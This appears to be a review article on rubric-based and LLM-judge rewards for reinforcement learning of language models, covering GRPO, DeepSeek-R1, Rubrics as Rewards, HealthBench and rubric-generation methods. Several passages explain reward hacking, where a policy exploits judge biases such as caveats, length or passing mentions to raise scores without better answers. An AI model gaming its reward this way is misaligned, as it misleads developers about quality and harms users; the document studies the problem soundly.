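# Rubric-guided and generative judge rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, 2024 to 2026

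## Rewards for answers that cannot be checked automatically

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method can work only about as well as the scoring does. The model being trained is called the policy, and an answer sampled from it during training is called a rollout. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

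A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute, by matching an answer or by running a test suite on code. For the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", a program can find the final number in the rollout, compare it with the correct answer, 24, and return 1 or 0. Other prompts have no single correct string to match, such as this invented medical question: "My father is 71 and takes warfarin. He started ibuprofen yesterday for his knee. Is that all right?" A good answer warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and refers the family to a doctor or pharmacist, without frightening them into stopping the warfarin on their own. Two doctors could write quite different good answers, and a bad answer could use most of the same words.

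Some subjects include both prompts whose answers can be checked automatically and prompts whose answers cannot. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the reasoning model R1 on 26,000 mathematics questions with answers that a program could check by matching. The team left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

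### From rewards to updates

Many of the experiments with judge rewards use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G rollouts, and each gets a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

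A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing a rollout's probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. PPO, the older standard algorithm, needs a second large network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group average instead.

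Suppose the policy answers the divisor question 16 times, the group size in the R1 runs, and gets it right 4 times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm. But if a judge gives twelve answers a 7 out of 10 and four answers an 8, the advantages are the same as in the divisor example, −0.58 for the 7s and +1.73 for the 8s. If the one-point gap is noise, GRPO gives it the same weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

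### Three ways to score an answer about warfarin

The oldest of the methods in common use is the scalar reward model, a network trained on preferences that outputs a number and no text. People (or another model) look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual training loss for a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

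where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the network scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. Once trained, it can give the warfarin answer a 2.3, say, and a developer who wants to know why 2.3 has nothing to read.

A developer can instead use a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, to give an answer a single overall rating from 1 to 10 (a Likert score). The judge can write out its reasons first, but the rating still depends on which qualities it treats as important and how heavily it weighs, for example, a missing warning against a clear and friendly tone.

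Or the developer hands the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is its weight. For the warfarin prompt the criteria might be a warning about bleeding (weight 5), advice to contact a doctor or pharmacist today (3), no suggestion to stop the warfarin unprompted (3) and plain wording (1). An answer that does everything except send the family to a doctor or pharmacist earns 9 of 12 points, and anyone can see where the other 3 went. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call criteria of this yes-or-no kind atomic: the judge decides whether an answer does something, not how well it does it.

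Shan and Shao argue for rubrics largely because developers can read the criteria and control what the reward favours. Both are real advantages for the developer, but a readable rubric can still omit what matters most, and the total score will then not measure it.

In practice, these methods are sometimes combined. DeepSeek trained R1's scalar reward model for helpfulness on the verdicts of a judge. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. They had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order assigned at random each time. They averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a score gap above 1, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs.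 These precautions indicate that the team expected the judge's verdicts to be biased by the position and length of the answers.

A judge or reward model can compare two answers, which is pairwise scoring, or score each answer separately, which is pointwise scoring. For its comparisons, DeepSeek prompted the judge to write its own answer first and then choose one of five labels, ranging from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek trained the R1 safety model pointwise, on single answers labeled safe or unsafe. Scalar reward models commonly combine the two methods, learning from pairs and then scoring answers one at a time. The choice also affects how many judgments a judge has to make. GRPO needs one score per rollout, and for 16 rollouts, comparing every pair takes 120 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes 16.

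In all of these methods, the policy trains on a proxy for what the developer cares about. Reward hacking means raising the optimized reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to answers with many caveats, GRPO will reinforce the rollouts with more caveats, and after enough updates the family with the warfarin question may have to search for the one sentence they needed. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the reward curve looks excellent throughout. Verifiable rewards can also be hacked, for instance when a test suite has gaps, but a program that compares a number with 24 leaves much less room for it.

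### Judges in training before 2025

The use of written principles to steer a training signal goes back at least to Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. In its reinforcement learning stage, a judge model compared two candidate answers to a prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle from a written list, the constitution. The researchers trained a scalar reward model on these picks and on human preferences about helpfulness, and that model scored the policy's rollouts.

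OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, by Tong Mu and colleagues (2024), used a judge's estimates directly in the policy's reward. For safety-related prompts, the judge received the prompt and one answer and estimated whether short propositions about the answer were true, for example that it contained an apology or that its tone was judgmental. OpenAI added a weighted sum of these estimates to the output of an ordinary scalar reward model and trained the policy on the total.

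In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, a judge model scored each answer using the prompt and the relevant text of the company's safety specifications. OpenAI used the scores first to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning, then as a reward on safety prompts during reinforcement learning. When the scores served as a reward, OpenAI hid the policy's chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) from the judge, to avoid training the policy to produce reasoning that merely looks good.

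Shan and Shao class Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as methods that use a fixed set of principles for all prompts, in contrast to later work such as Rubrics as Rewards, which writes criteria for each prompt. A probably more important difference is that the judge in these three projects mostly checked answers against the developer's own rules of conduct, and on such matters those rules are close to being the standard itself. But whether an answer to the warfarin question is sound depends on pharmacology, which a rubric can only approximate.

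### What DeepSeek reported about neural reward models

DeepSeek-R1 is usually cited for the claim that learned rewards fail under heavy training. The January 2025 paper calls a trained network that provides rewards, in place of fixed rules, a "neural reward model". The team did not use one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, because they found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" at large scale. They also wrote that retraining the reward model takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek researchers had tried such retraining in *DeepSeekMath*, where the GRPO rewards came from a learned model. They updated that model as the policy changed, since an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a newer policy.

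Secondary accounts have stretched the R1 statement. In *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, a blog post of July 2025, the author writes that DeepSeek cited reward hacking as its reason for not using evaluation by language models at any stage of R1's post-training. The paper describes something else. R1-Zero and R1 are different models, and R1 went through several stages:

| Stage | Source of the training signal | Learned model as scorer? |
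|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps | Rules for accuracy and format | No |
| R1: first fine-tuning | R1-Zero answers that passed rule-based filters, with rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 and human checks | No (DeepSeek-V3 only edited) |
| R1: first reinforcement learning stage | Rules, including one for keeping to a single language | No |
| R1: selection of about 800,000 fine-tuning examples | Rules, and for some reasoning data DeepSeek-V3 as judge with the reference answer in view | Yes |
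| R1: second reinforcement learning stage, 1,700 steps | Rules for reasoning prompts, helpfulness and safety reward models for general prompts | Yes, in the last 400 steps |

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero, for R1's first reinforcement learning stage, and for reasoning prompts in the second stage. It used them for general prompts, briefly, at the end of that stage. The current version of the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* covers R1 and describes this order correctly.

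Guo and colleagues deliberately kept training with the preference-based reward short because, they report, more steps may lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They regard scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem. Their evidence of reward hacking is thin for a finding cited so often. An appendix to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives a short explanation and one figure, in which the reward from the helpfulness model rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines.

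The figure shows that optimizing this reward model damaged a skill that a program can measure. It doesn't quite show that the answers became less helpful while the helpfulness score rose, which the definition of reward hacking requires. A policy updated to improve conversation could lose some programming ability even under a perfect helpfulness reward. DeepSeek's reading, that the policy learned to satisfy biases in the reward model, seems likely enough, but settling it would require an independent check on helpfulness.

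The finished R1 raises the same difficulty, even though its scores improved. Over the second reinforcement learning stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, so the short exposure to learned rewards did no visible harm there. The largest gains were on two tests of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. On both tests, GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers by comparing them in pairs. DeepSeek had also used the Arena-Hard prompt format to collect the verdicts behind its helpfulness reward model, so the policy was trained on one judge's preferences and then tested by another judge with much the same instructions. The paper also gives R1's position on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but that ranks the released model and can't isolate what the last 400 steps contributed. R1's answers may well have improved as much as the scores suggest,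 but the scores alone cannot establish it. Every method that trains a policy against a judge faces the same uncertainty about whether a higher judge score means a better answer.

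## How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training prompt its own rubric and had a judge turn it into a reward. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it in October, and ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in 2026. The versions differ in a few numbers, including the headline results.

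### From a question to sixteen scores

The process starts with a question that already has a reference answer, from a human expert or a stronger model. The team collected 20,166 medical and 20,625 science questions like this from public datasets. A language model (OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o) then writes the criteria for each question, using its reference answer. The instructions specify 7 to 20 criteria, and the average was 7.5, so the typical rubric must be close to the minimum. Other projects get their rubrics from other sources, such as doctors.

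Each criterion belongs to one of four categories. Essential criteria cover facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid, Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, Optional criteria cover style or extra depth, and Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes. One sample criterion in the instructions, marked Essential, requires the answer to name a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. The criterion contains the medical fact, so a judge only has to check whether the answer states it. Much of the method's appeal is that a strong model supplies the medical knowledge once, before training, and an inexpensive judge can then grade the answers.

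During training, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B (an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters), writes 16 rollouts for each question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads each rollout with the rubric and scores it. GRPO converts the 16 scores into advantages and updates the policy. The team repeated this process for 300 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

Many of the training questions are closer to the divisor problem than to the warfarin one. Half of the medical set asks for a diagnosis, and one sample criterion requires the answer to identify option (B). Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is a special case of their method, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. A fair number of their own training questions seem to fit that special case, with some explanation added to the answer.

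### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The team tried two ways of getting a single number out of a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately, and a program computes the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The reward is the weighted sum from Shan and Shao's survey divided by the total weight, where s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing keeps rewards between 0 and 1 regardless of the rubric's length. It doesn't change the update under GRPO, because all 16 rollouts for a prompt share the same denominator.

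In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric at once and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = f\big(x, y, \{(w_k, d_k)\}\big)$$

where d_k is the text of criterion k and f is the judge. No one specifies how f combines the criteria. The prompt tells the judge to consider them all "holistically" and to give answers that violate several of them a lower score.

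For explicit aggregation, the revised paper sets the weights at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall criteria (the July version had 0.8 for Pitfall). A rubric for the warfarin question might have one criterion in each category: the answer warns about bleeding (Essential), tells the family to call a doctor or pharmacist today (Important), names another painkiller to ask about (Optional), and avoids telling the father to stop his warfarin (Pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the Important one gets 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. An answer that meets only the Essential and Important criteria, and so tells the father to stop his warfarin, gets 1.7/2.9 = 0.59.

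An answer that leaves out the bleeding risk but meets every other criterion gets 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 of the full reward, although the team defines an answer that misses an Essential criterion as invalid. The penalty is even smaller in a longer rubric. The average medical rubric in the dataset has about 2.4 Essential, 2.6 Important, 1.7 Optional and 1.0 Pitfall criteria, with a total weight of roughly 5.6, so an answer that misses one Essential criterion and meets all the others gets 82% of the reward. A weighted sum always allows the other criteria to compensate for a missed one in this way. A judge that gives one overall rating can lower it as much as the omission warrants, provided it assesses the severity correctly.

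The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how Pitfall criteria are worded. According to a footnote, they describe good behaviour ("The response avoids misinformation"), so meeting one earns credit. But the instructions to the rubric writer, which the paper prints in full, require each Pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and carry a weight of −1 or −2. Explicit aggregation replaces those negative weights with a fixed weight of 0.9. If criteria with the negative wording reached the judge unchanged, an answer would therefore earn credit for making the mistake. The paper doesn't describe converting one wording into the other, though the team may have done so. If it didn't, explicit aggregation would have suffered more than implicit, because a judge that sees the label "Pitfall" next to a criterion can infer that meeting it is bad.

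### What the judge calls cost

Explicit aggregation needs one judge call per criterion. As an illustration, assume that each training step uses 96 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric. (The paper gives a batch size of 96 without specifying whether it counts prompts or rollouts. If it counts rollouts, all the totals below shrink by a factor of 16.)

| Per training step | Calls per rollout | Rollouts | Judge calls |
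|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit aggregation | 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Explicit aggregation | 7.5 | 1,536 | 11,520 |

Over 300 steps, implicit aggregation takes about 460,000 calls and explicit aggregation takes about 3.5 million. Each explicit call also repeats the question and the whole answer to get one yes or no.

Developers can get separate verdicts with less compute by asking for several at once. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four criteria in each request, which in the illustration would bring most rollouts down to two calls. *MatrixReward* (2026) measured the trade-off for a judge that compares answers in pairs. Judging every criterion in a separate call took 112 calls per group of rollouts and 2.00 billion tokens over the training run. Requesting all the verdicts on a pair together took 28 calls and 0.52 billion tokens, and the average score on four benchmarks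 fell only from 63.02 to 62.23. That paper calls the single-request variant "implicit" too, but its judge still returns a verdict on each criterion.

Skipping criteria that would provide little information also reduces the number of judge requests. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) chooses criteria with a technique from adaptive exams, which select each question for how much it is likely to reveal about the candidate. This kept the policy's scores close to those from full judging with about half the requests. The number of requests alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to give up separate verdicts.

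### HealthBench and its grader

For medicine, Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. The conversations range from emergencies to paperwork for clinicians. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the answers.

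*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, describes the benchmark's scoring rule. A grader model decides which criteria an answer meets, including criteria with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. The answer's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the largest positive total available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, gives the example of a woman who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. The positive criteria are worth 22 points, and inventing clinical information subtracts 8. An answer that meets every positive criterion but invents a clinical detail therefore scores 14/22, or 0.64, instead of 1.

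HealthBench uses explicit aggregation with penalties, which rewards answers that cover more of the listed points. Physicians who wrote their answers without AI help scored 0.13, slightly below the 0.16 that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. The physicians' advice was probably no worse, but they likely wrote short answers that said what they thought the patient needed to hear and missed many of the listed points.

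OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and checked it against doctors. The model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the check used 60,896 judgments in which a physician decided whether an answer met a criterion, and that GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709.

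For "met" verdicts, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the grader's "met" verdicts are right) and recall (how many of the truly met criteria the grader finds). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench's check computes F1 once for "met" and once for "not met", then takes the plain average, called macro F1. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

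The score of 0.709 is well above a trivial grader's. Matching the agreement between doctors is a modest standard, because the doctors often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas report agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians, and physicians split on 22.5% of cases. In the Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues, pairs of physicians who independently judged the same answers agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts. About 7% of the automated grader's verdicts changed when it judged the same material again.

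All 60,896 physician judgments concern 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. They don't measure how well a grader handles the tens of thousands of criteria that are each specific to one conversation, which are the kind Gunjal and colleagues train on. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. GRPO compares 16 answers from the same policy to the same question, and these will often be of similar quality. If so, much of the training signal comes from distinctions on which physicians disagree.

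### The experiments

The main experiment compared several rewards on the same questions. For the simple Likert reward, GPT-4o-mini saw only the question and the answer. For the reference Likert reward it also had the reference answer. The team also tried one fixed rubric for all prompts, with four general criteria such as correctness and conciseness. Besides 1,000 HealthBench conversations, they tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The July version gives these scores, in percent, with the standard deviation over four repeats of the science test:

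| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2 | 30.3 ± 2.9 |
| None (Alibaba's own chat version) | 23.6 | 36.0 ± 0.8 |
| Simple Likert | 24.9 | 34.1 ± 1.0 |
| Reference Likert | 31.6 | 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| Fixed general rubric, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 ± 3.7 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 ± 2.0 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 ± 4.1 |
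| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 ± 1.9 |

In the abstract of the July version, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 28% on HealthBench, from 24.9 to 31.9, and in the text they report a gain of 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In the abstract of the conference version, they report gains over direct Likert rewards of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The claimed gain on GPQA-Diamond thus shrank by almost half in the revision, while the one on HealthBench remained similar. The revised paper shows the main scores only in a chart.

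Simple Likert is a weak baseline because its judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The best rubric policy in the table scores 0.4 points higher than reference Likert on HealthBench and 0.8 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. The July abstract's claim of "matching or surpassing" rewards based on reference answers is fair.

A second experiment separates the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's. The team trained on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations, tested on 1,000 others, and used implicit aggregation for every rubric reward.

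| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (no reinforcement learning) | 20.4 |
| Simple Likert | 23.9 |
| Reference Likert | 31.7 |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Human rubrics | 34.8 |
| Synthetic rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9 |

The paper describes even the weakest rubric variant as one that "significantly surpasses" reference Likert, but the difference is 0.3 points. When Inspect Evals ran HealthBench on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 1.9 points, which implies roughly 1 point for 1,000 conversations. The paper's own results also vary by more than 0.3 points. Apparently the same set-up, using rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to reference answers, scores 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. The 1.1-point difference between human and synthetic rubrics is also too small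 to rank them.

We can be more confident in the larger gaps. Giving the judge a reference answer added about 8 points over simple Likert, and giving it a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer added about as much. The second result is arguably more useful than the one the authors stress, because many real questions have no reference answer. Rubrics that drew on references added another 4 points. The physicians who wrote the test criteria also wrote the human rubrics, but those rubrics produced no better policy than the synthetic ones, so familiarity with the physicians' style can't explain much of the gain.

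Gunjal and colleagues also took the rubrics apart:

- With one general rubric for all prompts, the score was 29.0%, against 37.2% for the full prompt-specific rubrics. Essential criteria alone gave 35.6%.
- Removing the weights gave 37.6%, and removing the Pitfall criteria gave 38.4%. Neither seems to have helped the policy. The authors suggest that a model finds it hard to anticipate the mistakes another model will make.
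- Among rubrics written without reference answers, GPT-4o's did best, at 34.2%. Those from o3-mini gave 32.4% and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 31.9%, so a much smaller writer cost little.

It follows that the content of the criteria matters much more than the weights, at least with a judge that gives one overall rating.

The paper's claim about small judges has weaker support. In one test the team took 4,203 HealthBench conversations with an ideal answer and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each answer, for instance by removing a safety warning or a dosage. Judges of every size, from 3 billion parameters up, rated the better answer higher more often when they had the rubric, and the small judges gained most. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as alignment with human preferences, though people only screened the pairs and never chose between the two answers. A checklist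 is also especially suited to catching changes like a deleted warning.

Training with different judges gave less clear results. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the rubric policy scored 26.7% and the simple Likert policy 22.0%, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. The rubric policy probably scored higher with the smaller judge because of noise. According to the abstract of the conference version, rubrics also reduce the variation between judges of different sizes. In the July numbers, the best and worst judges are 2.9 points apart with rubrics and 3.4 points apart without them.

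### One rating or many verdicts

In the main experiment, implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation on HealthBench with both sets of rubrics, by 5.5 points with o3-mini's and 2.1 with GPT-4o's. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that the judge balances criteria better than fixed weights do. The odd wording of the Pitfall criteria could also explain the difference. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much larger difference in the same direction. Across three training runs per reward, 8-billion-parameter policies averaged 47.6 when trained on one overall rating and 29.5 when trained on the standard rubric reward.

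*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean internet company NAVER, has a more mixed result. Explicit aggregation gave higher raw HealthBench scores than implicit aggregation, but much lower scores after adjustment for length. A plausible explanation is that summing separate verdicts rewards every extra point an answer covers without penalizing the added length. HealthBench also sums points, so its raw score rises along with the reward. A judge that rates the whole answer can lower its rating for padding.

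The success of implicit aggregation weakens one of the main arguments for rubrics, that developers can see what is being rewarded. They can still read the criteria, but GPT-4o-mini was in effect a Likert judge given a rubric. It returned only a rating between 1 and 10 and did not report which criteria the answer had failed. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit aggregation offers more transparency and control.

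### The same judge in training and testing

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards during training and also graded HealthBench at the end. Its scores don't match OpenAI's published ones. In Inspect Evals, GPT-4o-mini gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, compared with OpenAI's reported 0.16, and gave o3 about 0.51 on 250 conversations, compared with 0.60. This mismatch has little effect on comparisons among policies scored by the same grader.

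A bias in the judge could have a larger effect. If GPT-4o-mini counts a criterion as met whenever an answer mentions the topic in passing, the policy can learn to make passing mentions in training and earn points for them again on the test. The Likert policies were also trained against GPT-4o-mini, so they had the same chance to learn its general preferences. But only the rubric policies were trained on its verdicts on individual criteria, which is also how HealthBench scores answers. Scoring the answers with a stronger judge that was kept out of training would have shown how much of the gain was real. Other researchers have since measured how often GPT-4o-mini gets such verdicts wrong. Gunjal and colleagues list the lack of a controlled study of reward hacking among their limitations.

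GPQA-Diamond is a partial check because its score depends on choosing the right option. A model is used only when a program can't find the chosen option in the answer. The evidence there is much weaker. The best rubric policy in the July table beat simple Likert by 4.5 points. The standard deviation was 4.1 points over the four repeats, which reran the test without retraining the policy. Alibaba's chat version of the model, which had none of this training, scored 2.6 points below the best rubric policy and above all three policies that used explicit aggregation.

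A model's HealthBench score can rise while its performance on other tests of medical knowledge falls. The KMed report cites ConRub-Med, a project that trained Qwen3-32B with rubric rewards. The model's score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, rose from 9.46 to 33.17, while its score on MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, fell from 22.41 to 17.55.

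## Where the criteria come from

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model a reference answer and had it write the criteria. Many prompts have no reference answer, and other teams start from different material.

| Writer | What the writer sees | What the writer produces |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The prompt | Weighted criteria for that prompt |
| Model with reference material | The prompt and a reference answer or web documents | Criteria that contain the relevant facts |
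| Model with a contrast | The prompt, a better answer and a worse one | Criteria that explain the difference |
| Generator trained with its judge | The prompt | Criteria that lead this judge to the preferred answer |
| Model working during training | The prompt, fresh rollouts and the existing rubric | Extra criteria for what the rubric misses |

### Experts and reference material

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) measured the benefit of having people write the rubrics. Annotators wrote rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts, with about 10 criteria each, and experts wrote rubrics for 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with 18 criteria each. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these rubrics and, in separate runs, with rubrics that o3-mini wrote for the same prompts.

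The human rubrics did better on seven of nine measures, but mostly by small margins. They scored 61.0 against 58.8 on held-out everyday prompts, where they had an advantage because annotators had also written the test criteria. Their win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.4% against 39.5%, but 28.0% against 28.2% after adjusting for length. In Rubrics as Rewards, physicians' rubrics were no better than synthetic ones based on reference answers. Experts may still be needed to check criteria, but the case for having them write every rubric is weak.

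When no reference answer exists, a rubric writer can look up the facts. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a deep research agent, which searches the web and scientific papers in several steps and then writes a long answer with citations. One experiment compared rubrics written from the question alone with rubrics written from the question and web search results. After 500 training steps, the agent's average score over four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with the question-only rubrics and to 56.7 with the search-based ones.

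All of the improvement with closed-book rubrics came from one benchmark, on summarizing scientific literature. The policy got worse on the other three, including HealthBench, where its score fell from 37.5 to 34.8. Search-based rubrics kept the HealthBench score at 37.9, so in this experiment the searches mainly prevented losses.

### Criteria from a good and a bad answer

Preference data are much more plentiful than reference answers. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model a prompt and two or more answers ranked by preference, and asks for criteria that explain the ranking. The criteria are either hard rules that the prompt states, such as a word limit, or principles, such as sound reasoning.

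A rubric writer can derive a criterion without a reference answer by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one. For example, if the preferred answer to the warfarin question tells the family to see a pharmacist today and the rejected one only advises caution, the writer can make that same-day referral a criterion.

The same model then judges the answers again in pairs, with the rubric in view. The team discards a rubric if the model's judgments match the known preference in fewer than half of the pairs, and drops every pair that the model gets wrong. A prompt with only two answers has one pair, so the team keeps its rubric only if the model judges that pair correctly. The team then fine-tunes one copy of Qwen3-8B on the remaining data to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and another to pick the better of two answers using that rubric.

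Together they averaged 70.1% on ten tests of picking the better answer, compared with 61.7% for the best of four similar-sized judges from other projects and 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote a rubric and then judged. Rubrics can also help a judge without special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% on its own and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect depended heavily on the task. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise instructions and fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat.

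The criteria are only as good as the preferences they are derived from. For the medical and science prompts, Liu and colleagues generated several answers and let two existing reward models choose the best and worst. A criterion that explains such a choice may just describe a bias of the reward models. The consistency filter can't catch this, because it checks the rubric against the same choice.

*CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar method in which the writer uses a profile of each answer to produce a short rubric explaining the gap between the two answers. The method also keeps only rubrics that agree with the preference.

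### Training the writer and the judge together

The two OpenRubrics models learn separately by imitating examples. A rubric can resemble a good example and still be hard for the judge to apply. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains both models by reinforcement learning on preference pairs. After a warm-up on synthetic examples, Rubric-ARM alternates between the models, updating one while the other stays fixed. Updating both at once would make training unstable, because each model would be adapting to another that kept changing.

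Rubric-ARM's judge compares answers in pairs. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alternating training for a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, because its scores can be used directly in GRPO. Pointwise judging with a rubric is much harder. The combination of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 71.3% when comparing pairs but only 42.1% when scoring answers separately. On some of the two-answer tests, pointwise scoring did worse than guessing, presumably because ties count as errors and yes-or-no criteria produce many ties.

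To reduce ties, RUBRIC-ARROW uses the judge's probabilities in place of its verdicts:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(p_k^{\text{true}}-p_k^{\text{false}}\big)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here p_k^true is the probability the judge gives to "true" on criterion k. Suppose the criterion is "the answer warns about bleeding", and the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.60 for another. A yes-or-no judgment would mark both as yes, but if the remaining probability is on "false", the new scores are 0.90 and 0.20.

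Training then alternates between two phases, with GRPO doing the updates in both:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed while the judge scores both answers in a preference pair several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average.
2. The judge stays fixed while the writer produces several rubrics for the prompt. A rubric earns 1 if the judge, using it, scores the preferred answer higher. The writer loses some reward for length and repetition.

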